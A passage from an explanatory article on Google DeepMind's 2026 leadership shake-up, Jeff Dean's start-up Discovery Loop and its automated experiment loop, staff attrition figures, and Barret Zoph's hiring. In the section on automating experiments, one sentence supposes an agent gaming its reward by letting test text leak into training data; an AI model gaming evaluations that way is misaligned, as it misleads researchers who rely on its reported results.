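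The Financial Times reported that executives had become frustrated with Hassabis and that the change had been in the works for months, according to OODA Loop's summary. The newspaper's report draws on a dozen people familiar with the company. One engineer told Nolan that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for a while. The engineer said Google's usual answer to something that is badly underperforming is "a huge reorg", and suspected that the trouble with its models had sped up the shift of power.

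Nolan also heard complaints that Hassabis was rarely around. Another engineer had never seen him walk through the Gemini area of the office, whereas Brin was "incredibly hands-on". Google replied that Hassabis was often in the London office and regularly visited Mountain View. The complaint is not very revealing, because Hassabis had little reason to be in that part of the office if he handed Gemini to his deputies in 2023.

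Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription company Every, suggested a disagreement about research in an X post that Axios quoted. He wrote that Google needed to catch up in coding, while Hassabis thought other directions mattered more in the long run, such as world models, which learn to predict how an environment will behave. His account is an outsider's guess, but it fits what Hassabis has chosen to do next.

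The least supported guess is that Hassabis objected to Google's contract with the Pentagon. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group The Midas Project, suggested this to Field (2026), in *The messy politics behind Google's big AI shakeup*. Johnston noted that when Google bought DeepMind, it agreed not to sell the technology for military or intelligence purposes. Hassabis had also signed a public pledge against lethal autonomous weapons in 2018. He may well dislike the contract, but he did not mention it in his note, and he accepted a senior post at Google's parent company.

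Hassabis's explanation and the commercial one are compatible. He prefers science to management, and Google wanted someone who would concentrate on Gemini, so both sides could have welcomed the change. The timing is also consistent, since Pichai's "long discussing" matches the months that the Financial Times reported.

The timing also partly supports Google's claim that the two moves were separate. According to Investing.com, Dean said he had begun planning his company only five weeks earlier, when the talks about Hassabis's new role were probably well under way. However, Dean may have known about those talks when he decided to leave.

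## How and why the four founders of Discovery Loop left

If Dean began planning the company five weeks before the launch, he started around 1 July. Shazeer had announced his move to OpenAI two weeks earlier, and Google had just missed its June date for Gemini 3.5 Pro. Either event could have influenced Dean's decision to leave, but there is no direct evidence that one did.

In June, Dean told computer science graduates at the University of Washington, where he had studied, that he "got the itch to join a startup in 1999". He joined Google, which then had 20 people in a Palo Alto office. GeekWire suggested that Dean, now 58, had the itch again.

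The founders could move quickly because they already knew each other. In the thread on X that announced the company, Dean wrote that the four had worked together for 14 to 30 years. They prepared slides and showed them to a handful of venture capital firms. Jacobs, a co-founder of Radical Ventures, one of the two firms that led the investment, reproduced the thread and some of the slides in *Radical Reads*. He wrote in the week of the launch that the team had presented to Radical "just a few weeks back". On 5 August the founders had chosen their main investors but had not finished raising the money, and they still needed an office and a staff.

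Pichai tried several times to persuade Dean and the others to stay, according to *只失业了一秒钟！离开谷歌后，“AI教父”创业了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The article does not give a source for this or describe what he offered, but the claim is plausible because Google was already paying large bonuses to keep other researchers. In the messages that he and Hassabis published on 5 August, Pichai wrote that Dean "wants to try something new" and that Google was excited to support him. Dean told colleagues that Pichai had been understanding. Pichai probably opposed the plan at first, then settled for a share in it when he could not change their minds.

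### Dean's last two days

At KDD 2026, a data-mining conference in Jeju, South Korea, Dean later showed an hour-by-hour timetable of his departure, according to WorldPing's *Tears, explosion of sad emojis*. The fullest account is 凤凰网's *《置身谷内》！Jeff Dean上顶会自曝离职现场* (2026).

Early on Wednesday 5 August, only about 12 people at Google knew that Dean was leaving. At 8:30 he told 139 "close colleagues" on a video call. People cried and filled the chat with hearts and sad faces, and one joked about starting a fundraiser for him. At 9:00 he emailed Google's staff and publicly announced Discovery Loop. It was then noon in New York and 5 p.m. in London, which fits the sudden drop in Alphabet's shares and the end-of-day shock in the London office.

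Dean's email named all four founders, so Google's staff could learn from it that morning that Vinyals, whom Pichai's memo had left out, was also leaving. Dean said he was writing because he did not want colleagues to hear the news second-hand. He wrote warmly about Google and said that the company and Gemini were still in a very good position.

At 14:30 about 1,500 people came to say goodbye in a Google café that normally holds about 300. Dean then went to his usual yoga class at 19:00 and played in a league football match at 20:30. When he got home at 22:30, he had 400 messages in his internal work account, which he would lose access to the next day. He had answered them all by 02:30.

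Another 250 messages had arrived by the time Dean woke up on Thursday. About 500 people had also replied to his farewell email, but he could keep those replies because he had copied in his private Gmail address. He had answered nearly all the internal messages by 17:20, when he had to close his laptop for the last time. He handed it in with his badge and posted a photograph of the two with the caption "Turned it in…". The photograph got more than 2.8 million views, according to WorldPing's *Google's 30th employee Jeff Dean shows what he returned*. The laptop was a cheap Chromebook. Dean often ran to work, so he kept one computer at home and another at the office, and he had thought it too expensive for Google to buy him two Macs.

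A report that Google closed Dean's account is unconfirmed. Companies routinely close work accounts when employees leave, and the timetable describes only a routine closure.

In the timetable, Dean listed himself as "Unemployed" at 23:59:59 on Thursday and as chief executive of Discovery Loop one second later. On Friday he gave a talk at Stanford that he had agreed to months before, then looked at six possible offices in 80 minutes.

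Twelve people knew of the departures in advance. Pichai must have been one of them, since Alphabet had agreed to invest, and Kavukcuoglu presumably was too, so senior managers could have planned for Dean's absence. But most of the engineers who worked with him had less than two working days to ask him for the unwritten judgements about future chips that they would need, and he spent much of that time saying goodbye. The two companies plan to keep collaborating on research, so some of those engineers may still be able to ask him, within any limits set by the lawyers.

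### Why leave a laboratory that could do the same work?

In his farewell letter, Dean wrote that the four wanted to explore, in a smaller setting, how AI and automated tools could speed up research. Four months later, Dean (2026) stressed the same advantages in *Our Seed Round*. He credited the company's early progress to enough computing power and the "freedom to build things quickly", and wrote that he looked for people who "collaborate rather than compete". He did not criticise Google, though readers who knew about its rival factions and competing coding tools could draw a comparison.

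肖 (2026), in *谷歌AI人事动荡*, argued that Google DeepMind was able to do this kind of research but no longer had much room for it. Pichai wanted the laboratory to focus on the areas where it still needed to improve. In practice, 肖 wrote, researchers and chips would have to go to Gemini's most urgent weaknesses and Google's most important products. 快刀青衣 (2026), in *谷歌四位大神离职创业，老东家出钱又出算力*, wrote that top researchers mainly want the power to decide how to use resources, and that a company that concentrates its resources on one main project takes that power away from anyone with a different idea.

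This explanation has some merit, but it doesn't fit Dean well. He had pressed Google to pool its computing power before Gemini began, and some of his own staff had been unusually free to work on other projects.

Google was also interested in the subject. Brin was reportedly steering resources towards AI that improves itself, and automating machine-learning research is a large part of that. If Dean had wanted to lead such a project inside Google, Brin would probably have backed him.

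The argument works better as a prediction of what would have happened had they stayed. Under Kavukcuoglu, researchers would have had to justify using chips on projects that did not help Gemini soon. Dean could probably have protected his own project, but he would still have had to negotiate for computing power with the Gemini team and the cloud division, both short of it, and to work with software that thousands of other engineers also depended on.

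The founders were also attracted by owning part of a new company and choosing everyone who works there, neither of which Google could easily match. Discovery Loop had 43 people in December, whereas Dean had once led about 4,400 at Google.

Most of this evidence comes from Dean, who wrote the farewell letter, the launch thread and the December post, so it is weaker evidence about the other three. Vinyals, for example, was working on agents, where Google was behind and under great pressure to catch up, so the prospect of a narrower focus on Gemini may have looked different to him.

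### Automating the experimental loop

Dean described the company's approach as automating "the experimental loop". A system proposes an experiment, runs it, evaluates the result and uses what it learns to propose the next one. It can pursue many lines of inquiry at once and repeat the loop thousands of times for each.

The company is starting with machine learning. Suppose the aim is to train a language model better without using more chips. At each step of training, the software adjusts the model's parameters by an amount that depends on a setting called the learning rate. If *w* is a parameter and *g* is the slope of the penalty with respect to it, the simplest rule is

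*w* (new) = *w* (old) − learning rate × *g*.

A high rate makes progress quickly but overshoots, and a low rate wastes computing time. Engineers therefore usually lower the rate as training goes on, and they have to decide how. One turn of the loop might go like this:

1. **Propose.** An agent suggests keeping the rate constant for the first 80% of training and then lowering it quickly, instead of lowering it gradually throughout.
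2. **Run.** It writes the code and trains several small models each way, with the same data and the same number of steps.
3. **Evaluate.** It compares their average penalties on text that none of the models saw in training.
4. **Repeat.** If the new schedule wins, the agent tries 70% and 90%, and then a larger model. If it loses, the agent records the failure and tries something else.

Meanwhile, other agents could be testing changes to the training data or the design of the network.

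Le has worked on a narrower version of this idea before. In 2016 he and Barret Zoph, then a colleague at Google Brain, used one neural network to propose designs for others. Their software trained each design, measured its accuracy and used the score to improve the next proposals. It tested 12,800 designs in one search. The software could only choose from options they had set in advance, such as the size of each layer, whereas an agent that writes its own code can change almost anything.

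Automation should help most where researchers currently run out of time. Improvements that work separately often clash, as Shazeer had warned. Ten promising changes can form 45 pairs and 1,024 combinations, including the one that uses none of them. Working through those by hand would be tedious, but agents could test many of them on small models.

It also makes some old problems worse. Two otherwise identical training runs end with slightly different scores because of chance, for example in the order of the data. If agents test 1,000 changes that do nothing, the luckiest will typically look better than average by more than three times the usual random variation, and someone who saw only that result could easily take it for a discovery. The system has to repeat its best experiments from fresh starting points before relying on the results, which uses up some of the time it has saved. An agent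 rewarded for a lower penalty might also find a way to cheat, such as letting the test text into the training data.

The largest experiments remain expensive even if they need little human work. A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and nobody can afford to train thousands of large models to find out. For large models, the company will still depend on the judgement of people like Dean and Vinyals, unless its system learns to predict the results of large experiments from small ones. That would be a major advance and perhaps the most valuable thing Discovery Loop could produce.

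### From machine learning to other sciences

Machine learning is a convenient place to start because every step happens inside a computer and the founders can use the results themselves. Dean wrote in the launch thread that they would be their "own first customers". A better training method would improve the models that run the agents, and better agents might find further improvements. It is uncertain whether the gains would keep growing, since each new improvement may be harder to find than the last.

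Dean thinks the approach could later help with parts of nearly all 14 Grand Challenges for Engineering, a list by the US National Academy of Engineering that includes cheaper solar power, energy from fusion and better medicines. The AI Corner quoted a remark about the many fields that "you can fully computerize", where a loop can run fastest. Other parts of the challenges need physical tests. An agent can simulate a new solar material overnight, but a person or robot still has to make the material and leave it in the sun to see how long it lasts.

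Dean reported that by 2 December the company had run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops on its models, its infrastructure and problems it expected to face later. That averages about 42 a day since the launch. The number is hard to interpret because he did not define a loop, which could be a five-minute test of some code or a week of training. He also did not report how many loops had found an improvement.

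In the first several days, the team organised its system around its own software for storing files, tracking changes to code and sharing out work among machines, along with a tool in which people and agents write code. Team members had built much of Google's equivalent, which helps explain the speed. Because the team owns all of this software, agents can change any part of it and measure the effect. That would be much harder at Google, where other teams rely on the same systems.

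Dean also wrote that the staff's productivity per person was at least ten times what they had seen elsewhere, based on "various metrics" that he did not name. A new company with no old software to maintain and no customers to support ought to look productive, so even an accurate figure would not show that the loop was responsible. Results that outsiders can test would be much better evidence than a productivity figure. Discovery Loop has shared early results with a small group of companies.

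### A public benefit corporation

Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation registered in Delaware, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), the law firm that advised it on the launch. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company that can sell shares and pay dividends, but its charter must name a public benefit. Delaware law requires its directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter.

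For example, suppose the company found a method that would help many laboratories design medicines, and one drug maker offered a high price for exclusive use. The directors could license the method widely for less money and cite the charter to justify the decision. In an ordinary company, they would be expected to justify it as good for shareholders in the long run, though courts usually give directors wide latitude to make that case.

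The law allows such a choice but does little to require it. If the directors put profit first, only shareholders can sue, and those who sue must together hold at least 2% of the shares. Shareholders also elect the directors. The company must report to its shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years, but it need not publish the report. Dean described the company's aim as bringing "the benefits of science and technology to the world much faster", which would fit almost any successful research business.

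OpenAI's main business and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations, and that has not stopped either from competing hard or raising enormous sums. The founders probably gain more independence from owning a young private company than from its legal form, since they do not have to publish quarterly results and have no search business to protect.

### The backers

Dean announced on 2 December that Discovery Loop's seed round, the first large sale of shares to outside investors, had closed at $1.2 billion. Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led the round, and Lightspeed, Kleiner Perkins, Doerr Capital and Alphabet joined them. Investors had offered more than the company wanted to take. The amount raised is slightly more than David Silver's start-up raised in its first round, and comes to about $28 million for each of the 43 employees. The company will presumably spend much of it on computing.

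More than 200 individuals also invested, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of neural networks; Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing method CRISPR; and Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet.

Many of the backers have old ties to Google. Kleiner Perkins invested in Google in 1999, the year Dean arrived, and John Doerr, whose own firm is Doerr Capital, joined Google's board that year. Hinton worked with Dean at Google for a decade. John Hennessy, another individual investor, became Alphabet's chairman in 2018. These people know the founders' abilities unusually well, so their support means something. It shows confidence in the four founders more than in the company's technology, since most of the main backers committed before the company had any technology.

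### What Google keeps

Pichai described Google as a founding investor and cloud partner of the new company. Google is also providing the computing for the company's first year, according to a Wired report cited in *Four Top Google Scientists Are Leaving to Start Their Own AI Company* (Small, 2026). 快刀青衣 noted that the two sides will continue to work together on machine-learning systems and infrastructure.

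快刀青衣 took this to mean that Google had redrawn the boundary of the company. The founders no longer work at Google, but the money, the computing and some of the research remain connected to it. 肖 argued that Dean's exit might be a loss for Google DeepMind but not for Google's cloud division or for Alphabet as an investor.

肖's version is closer to the truth, although the financial gains are small for a company of Alphabet's size. Alphabet supplied only part of the seed round, and the entire round equals about 5% of Google Cloud's second-quarter revenue. The stake could become valuable if Discovery Loop does very well. The cloud division gains a demanding customer that may grow, but it was already short of chips, so it will have to take this capacity from someone else, possibly Google's own researchers.

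The research collaboration could be worth more. Dean knows what Google's next chips are supposed to do, and his company will run many experiments on Google's cloud. If those experiments use TPUs, Google's engineers could learn early where the chips are slow or awkward to program. They may also hear about new training methods sooner than they would from a company with no connection to Google.

Alphabet's minority stake in Discovery Loop does not replace two technical co-leads. As a shareholder, Alphabet cannot have Vinyals work out why a Gemini agent keeps failing or Dean settle an argument about the next model's design. A minority stake also does not normally include the right to use a company's inventions. Unless its contract gives it more, Google may have to buy Discovery Loop's tools on the same terms as OpenAI and Anthropic. The start-up could also become a competitor, because it is building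 its own AI models.

The investment looks better compared with the June departures of Shazeer and Jumper, who went to companies whose models compete directly with Gemini. The four founders were apparently going to leave no matter what Pichai offered, and by backing them Google stayed on friendly terms with them and kept them on its cloud, at least for a year.

It may also hope to get them back one day. The Character.AI deal brought Shazeer back, though he stayed for less than two years.

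## Was it an exodus? The argument of August 2026

Dean and his co-founders left on friendly terms, but this did little to calm the press. On 5 August, Siegler added up the summer's losses in *Google's Mind Is Now Less Deep* and concluded that "it looks like an exodus". Two weeks later, The Week used the word in a headline. "Exodus" can mean that a great many people are leaving or that the most important ones are, and the evidence for these two claims is very different.

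### The people Google could least spare

Siegler's list included Shazeer, Jumper, the four founders and Peter Norvig, a research leader at Google for 25 years who had joined a start-up called Recursive Superintelligence. Siegler doubted that any company had lost so much talent so quickly. He quoted the journalist Steven Levy, who compared the exit of Dean and Ghemawat to Mick Jagger and Keith Richards leaving the Rolling Stones to start a new band.

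The argument for taking a few exits seriously is that few people know how to train a frontier model, one close to the most capable yet built. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that these people affect how fast a laboratory improves its models and whether it can attract the next wave of researchers. Axios noted that one major departure can prompt others. Adler and Pritzel followed Jumper to Anthropic within days, which fits that pattern, though the three may have decided independently.

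Techzine's *Google departures spell trouble for Gemini* connected the exits to Google's products. Google's last truly competitive model, Gemini 3 Pro, dated from November 2025, and Chinese models that anyone can download had overtaken its newer releases. Google had also discontinued its coding tool Gemini CLI, and another of its coding tools, Antigravity, faced fierce criticism. Techzine took the departures as a hint of "bigger trouble". Hsiao (2026), in *Google's AI leadership shake-up puts Gemini execution and research retention under pressure*, argued that this was a particularly bad time for instability at the top of Google's research organisation.

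### Google's answer and its critics

In his memo of 5 August, Pichai wrote that Google had "amazing talent, world-class compute" and products that brought AI to more people than any other company's. Hassabis added that only Google had the "full stack", meaning everything from chips and data centres to models and apps.

Hill-Smith of Artificial Analysis made a similar case from outside Google. He told Nolan that OpenAI and Anthropic have to win on models because models are central to their business. He said Google could do very well without the best model, thanks to its chips, cloud services and apps. Kahn thought Google would probably do fine because of its enormous reach, as long as it more or less kept up.

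This argument defends Alphabet's business well but Gemini poorly, because it accepts that Gemini may stay behind. Google already had the computing power and the users in July, when Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late. Kahn also pointed out that a company playing only not to lose is unlikely to keep the best researchers. Techzine expected Google's advantage in hardware to shrink as OpenAI and Anthropic developed their own.

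Despite his alarming list, Siegler argued that the news was less dire than it looked. Dean and the others had spent decades at Google and wanted to try a start-up during a boom. Kavukcuoglu was already running Gemini and was staying. Siegler thought a shake-up might even help, since things had not been going well. He once worked for Google's venture capital fund, but he had left a couple of years earlier and wrote that he had no inside information.

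Both sides have to explain why Gemini fell behind while the people who left were still there. New leaders might do better if the co-leads had chosen the wrong priorities, but losing the co-leads would make things worse if they had done well despite too few chips and too little coding data. Gemini 3 briefly led the field under the same leaders, so they could run a winning project. Kavukcuoglu was in charge of the models when Google neglected coding, so the reorganisation may not have removed the cause of the trouble.

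The argument that Google is funding the departing researchers' venture applies only to the four founders. Shazeer, Jumper, Adler and Pritzel instead went to direct competitors.

### How many people were leaving

Two published headcounts show Google DeepMind growing fast before August 2026, though both include staff who aren't researchers. The Information put the whole staff at about 5,600 in September 2025, up from 2,500 two years earlier, partly because Google had moved other teams into the laboratory, such as the one behind the Gemini app. Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at DeepMind?* gives a lower figure, 4,013, for the first quarter of 2026, up by a third from a year earlier.

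The best data on who came and went are from Zeki Data, a British company that shared its analysis with Nolan. In August 2026 Zeki compiled public information on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. It may have missed some people, because not everyone makes their job public. It also left out managers and executives, so its figures probably exclude several of the best-known people who left that summer, such as Shazeer and Jumper, who were vice presidents.

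In the third quarter of 2026, Google DeepMind hired about two such people for each one who left, compared with about twelve in the second quarter of 2023. The ratio probably did fall, but the 2023 figure may be too high. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in April 2023, and Zeki may have counted people who moved across from Brain as new hires.

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm whose software tracks 650 million professionals, calculated how many people hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still with the same company two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*.

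| | Hires per leaver (Zeki) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff (Zeki) | Still there after two years (SignalFire) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | 78% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | not reported | 64% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 67% |
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 80% |

The hiring ratios make Google DeepMind look far worse than Anthropic, but they depend on growth as well as on departures. Suppose two laboratories each lose 10% of their staff in a year. A laboratory that doubles in size has to hire eleven people for each one who leaves, while one that grows by 10% hires only two, even though staff are equally likely to leave either.

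A rough attrition rate, the share of staff who leave in a year, can be worked out from the same figures. If a laboratory grows by *g* and hires *R* people per leaver, then

attrition = *g* ÷ (*R* − 1).

This gives about 7% for Anthropic, 21% for OpenAI and 27% for Google DeepMind. The Google DeepMind figure is probably too high, because it combines an average growth rate over several years with the hiring ratio for a single unfinished quarter. Google DeepMind's hiring ratio has fallen so far that it is presumably growing more slowly than its average.

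SignalFire's figure of 78% retention over two years implies a lower attrition rate, about 12% a year, since 0.88 × 0.88 is about 0.78. In the period SignalFire studied, Google DeepMind kept its staff nearly as well as Anthropic and clearly better than OpenAI or Meta. Its attrition has probably risen since then, but even the high estimate is not far above OpenAI's rate.

Some of Zeki's more alarming findings also look milder on inspection. In the year to August, specialists in large language models and in multimodal systems, which handle images and sound as well as text, made up 19.2% of the people who left Google DeepMind and 15.6% of those who joined. Nolan reported this as a net loss. But if two people joined for each one who left, the laboratory gained about 31 such specialists and lost about 19 for every 100 people who left, so their number probably grew.

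Zeki also found that 13 of the 29 people listed as authors on the 2021 AlphaFold2 paper had since left. That is a heavy loss for one team, but over five years it comes to about 11% a year, close to the ordinary departure rate implied by SignalFire's data.

The decline in Europe is harder to explain away. Google DeepMind made 49% of the research and advanced engineering hires that Zeki recorded in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, and 18.6% in 2025–26. If hiring in the region grew by 23% a year, the rate Zeki found for the whole sector, Google DeepMind's own hiring there fell by about 30%. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, said Google DeepMind had held "the crown in Europe forever" before its position started to erode.

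### Two ways to do the sum

At least nine well-known people left or announced their departure between June and August: Shazeer, Jumper, Adler, Pritzel, Turner, Dean, Ghemawat, Vinyals and Le. As a share of the laboratory's staff, this is tiny:

- 9 ÷ 5,600 = 0.16%, using The Information's headcount
- 9 ÷ 4,013 = 0.22%, using Revelio's

The share of researchers who left must be higher, because both headcounts include other staff. But even if the laboratory had only 1,000 researchers, nine would be less than 1% of them.

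For Gemini's technical co-leads the result is very different:

- 3 ÷ 3 = 100%

Siegler counted Kavukcuoglu as a fourth co-lead, which lowers the share to 75%. But Kavukcuoglu ranked above the other three and did a different job, so three out of three better describes what happened to that role.

The results are so far apart because the staff calculation counts every employee equally, while the co-lead calculation counts only the three people who held that title. The staff figure would still be 0.16% if nine recent graduates had left instead. Promoting three excellent deputies the next morning would not change the co-lead figure of 100%.

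Neither calculation measures how much of each person's work was unfinished, how well colleagues understood it or whom Google hired afterwards. The staff calculation also leaves out departures the press did not notice. At an attrition rate of 12%, a laboratory of 4,000 people would lose about 480 a year, so the nine would be a very small part of ordinary turnover. A few of the others who left may have known things about Gemini that were just as hard to replace.

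The word "exodus" therefore fits Gemini's technical leadership but not the laboratory as a whole, which was still hiring more people than it lost.

### Exits at other laboratories

Rival laboratories were losing prominent people too. In April 2026 three senior executives left OpenAI within ten days, according to TensorFeed, an AI news site. By then, all 11 of Elon Musk's co-founders had left xAI. In June, the same week that Shazeer and Jumper announced their moves, Barret Zoph left OpenAI for the second time and Nvidia hired the team behind the start-up Essential AI.

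Keenable's *DeepMind bled in June, OpenAI in August* (2026), a list compiled by software from public reports, contains 20 direct moves between eight laboratories from January to 1 September. It describes Google DeepMind's five losses in June, four of them to Anthropic, as the biggest single event of the year, and says OpenAI's losses followed in August. The list should be treated with caution because Keenable's *Meta raided OpenAI in mid-2025, then Anthropic drained Google DeepMind* counts five June moves to Anthropic. The list also covers only moves between the eight laboratories, so it leaves out Discovery Loop.

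The longer of the two lists, which goes back to February 2025, shows that Google was not the first company to lose staff. The most common move was from OpenAI to Meta, which accounted for 12 of the 43, ten of them in June and July 2025. Zoph's former start-up, Thinking Machines Lab, hired five founding researchers in February 2025 and has lost seven people since late that year, four of them to OpenAI.

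xAI is the most useful comparison, because it lost an even larger group of leaders than Gemini did. In August its best model still ranked above Google's strongest release on Artificial Analysis' overall index. The founders may have done much of the work before they left, and xAI had plenty of computing power, so this does not prove that they were easy to replace. But it does show that a laboratory can lose nearly all its founders and remain competitive, at least for some months.

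Anthropic was the main exception to the general turnover, drawing people from its other rivals as well as from Google. SignalFire found that nearly 11 engineers left Google DeepMind for Anthropic for each one who went the other way. The ratio for OpenAI was eight to one. Part of the difference is probably that a bigger laboratory has more people who might leave. SignalFire made a similar point about Google DeepMind's "larger, tenured team", but still found the scale of the shift striking.

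So competition for researchers was a problem across the industry. Google was unusual in losing all of one model's technical co-leads within seven weeks, while that model was behind schedule.

### Why people left

**Shares in private companies.** Google pays its staff largely in Alphabet shares. These have less room to grow than shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, which had yet to go public. Alphabet was already worth more than $4 trillion, according to an article by 肖 summarising Business Insider. For its shares to grow tenfold, Alphabet would have to be worth over $40 trillion, more than the US economy produces in a year.

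The destinations in Zeki's data partly fit the share-sale explanation. Of the people who left Google DeepMind in the previous year, 25% went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI. But 21% went to Meta, which has been public since 2012 and attracted researchers with very large pay packages. Money in general therefore explains the departures better than the coming share sales alone.

Kahn reported that Google tried to compete by giving some researchers special stock awards that vested faster. Faster vesting makes Google's pay more attractive, but a researcher whose shares have already vested gives up less by leaving.

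Evidence that competition for computing power contributed to the departures is unusually direct, because some of those who left gave it as their reason. Several former employees said they had founded start-ups so that they could buy or guarantee the computing power they needed, according to Hoodline (2026), which summarised the Los Angeles Times. Google also had to serve its cloud customers, who had signed contracts for more than $460 billion of future services.

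Some of those customers compete with Gemini. The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages* and The Next Web's *Google Cloud is booming by selling the AI chips* cite a CNBC report that researchers were frustrated at being short of TPUs while the cloud division sold them to Anthropic. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that Anthropic would buy more than 20% of all TPUs shipped between mid-2026 and the end of 2027. Anthropic also rents hundreds of thousands more, which the estimate excludes, so a researcher who leaves Google for Anthropic may well still use Google's chips.

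The shortage of computing power probably explains the exits of less senior people better than those of Dean or Shazeer. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, described Google as rationing computing power by managers' seniority, according to The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity*. If so, Dean and Shazeer, as Gemini's co-leads, would have been among the first to get it.

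The complaints that Kahn heard about bureaucracy were not new. Before Shazeer first left in 2021, an anonymous memo, widely believed to be his, criticised Google as too slow and too risk-averse to succeed in AI. But he came back in 2024 knowing what the company was like. Such long-standing complaints do not explain why so many senior people left in the summer of 2026, although bureaucracy may have made them readier to accept an offer.

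**Lagging models.** Former employees cited frustration with Google's position, and the timing of the slump fits the June exits. But SignalFire had already found the strong flow to Anthropic in May 2025, before Gemini 3 took the lead and then lost it, so the 2026 slump cannot have started that flow. The ten researchers who moved from OpenAI to Meta in mid-2025 also left a stronger laboratory for a weaker one. Being behind probably made Google's staff easier to recruit, but other things clearly mattered too.

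**The change from research to products.** One former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publishing rules, with a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers. The laboratory replied that it remained committed to publishing research.

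Hurd noted that hiring and retention worsened around the same time. The timing is weak evidence, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic also keep many of their training methods secret, so someone who mainly wanted to publish would have had little reason to move there. The loss of freedom to choose a subject is a more convincing motive, particularly for scientists the laboratory had moved to Gemini.

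**The wish to found a company** explains the exits to start-ups, and by 2026 raising money for one was easy. TensorFeed reported that AI start-ups founded since January 2025 had raised $18.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, after $27.9 billion in all of 2025. Silver left to found a company, as did Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, who set up Reflection AI in 2024. Hurd said that researchers who start companies tend to take some of their friends with them.

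Some founders said independence mattered more to them than money. Dean told the New York Times that his company might make decisions that were not in its purest financial interest, Axios reported. The wish for independence is also hard to separate from the shortage of chips, because a founder who has raised a billion dollars can rent many chips and decide what to run on them without asking anyone else at the company. Bloomberg's report on researchers queueing for TPUs, which The Next Web summarised, gave Antonoglou as an example of someone who left for a start-up as computing power became harder to get.

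## Barret Zoph and the other hires from late August

While the press was arguing about an exodus, Google DeepMind hired Barret Zoph, a well-known researcher, as a vice president of research. He announced the move on Wednesday 26 August, as Bueno Rebolledo and Bhat reported in *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google* (2026). Zoph had previously spent six years at Google Brain before working on ChatGPT at OpenAI.

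Zoph wrote on X that he would work on reinforcement learning and post-training, the later stages that turn a pre-trained model into an assistant or agent. He promised more news later and said that Google had everything it needed to keep succeeding in AI, according to 机器之心's *被开除的Thinking Machines CTO，又离开OpenAI回谷歌了* (2026). Google spokesperson Thomas Schoenfelder said the company looked forward to having Zoph's expertise in both areas on the Gemini team, according to IT之家's *OpenAI前研究员巴雷特·佐夫重返谷歌，助力Gemini研发* (2026).

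Zoph's remit is post-training, where a laboratory shapes a model for its users, so the hire fits Pichai's wish to concentrate on Gemini. This counts against the suggestion in The Next Web's *Barret Zoph is going back to Google* that Google hired him to hold its research together while it reorganised everything else around products. The article also wrongly claims that neither Zoph nor Google had described his work, though neither said how many people he would manage or whether he would take over an existing team.

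### From Google Brain to OpenAI and back

| Dates | Employer | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2022 | Google Brain | Resident, then research scientist |
| 2022 to September 2024 | OpenAI | Post-training, eventually as vice president of research |
| February 2025 to January 2026 | Thinking Machines Lab | Co-founder and chief technology officer |
| January to June 2026 | OpenAI | Head of the enterprise business |
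| From August 2026 | Google DeepMind | Vice president of research |

Zoph studied computer science at the University of Southern California, where he worked on machine translation. He joined Google Brain in 2016 through its residency, a programme for people new to AI research. He moved to OpenAI in August 2022 according to IT之家, or in September according to 机器之心. His team there eventually covered ChatGPT, search, tool use, evaluation and alignment.

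Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, announced on 25 September 2024 that she was leaving. A few hours later, Zoph and Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, said they were leaving too. In February 2025 Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab with a group that included Zoph, Luke Metz and John Schulman, according to Neowin's *Thinking Machines Lab CTO Barret Zoph returns to OpenAI in surprise move*.

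The start-up raised about $2 billion that July, at a valuation of about $12 billion, and released its first product, Tinker, in October. Tinker helps researchers and developers fine-tune models that other organisations have made available, giving the models extra training for a particular task. Zoph therefore stayed close to post-training, though on a much smaller scale than at OpenAI.

### The split of January 2026

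On Wednesday 14 January 2026 Murati announced that the company and Zoph had parted ways. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, announced 58 minutes later, by 机器之心's count, that OpenAI was rehiring him. Metz and Sam Schoenholz, another member of the founding team, went with him.

The accounts differ on why Murati dismissed Zoph:

- **Murati** told staff that the company had ended Zoph's employment because of "unethical conduct", according to a report by the technology publication Core Memory, which Kahn and Goldman (2026) cite in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*.
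- **Zoph** says that Murati fired him only after he had given notice, according to Drecksler (2026), in *Google hires Thinking Machines co-founder Barret Zoph as a VP of research*.
- **Simo** wrote to OpenAI's staff that Zoph had told Murati on Monday he was considering leaving, and that she fired him on Wednesday. Simo added that OpenAI did not share Murati's concerns.
- **An unnamed source** told Wired that Zoph had passed confidential information to competitors, according to The Decoder. Wired had not been able to check this with Zoph.

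Murati, Zoph and Simo agree that Murati ended Zoph's employment. They disagree mainly about her reason. Simo says Zoph had already told Murati he was considering leaving, while Zoph says he had already given her notice. Simo said the hiring had been "in the works for several weeks", so Zoph had probably been talking to OpenAI well before that Monday.

The accusations come from unnamed sources and from a company that was losing a co-founder to a competitor. OpenAI's defence of Zoph is not independent either, because OpenAI wanted to hire him. Google's decision to hire him suggests that the accusations did not worry the company, but does not show that they were false.

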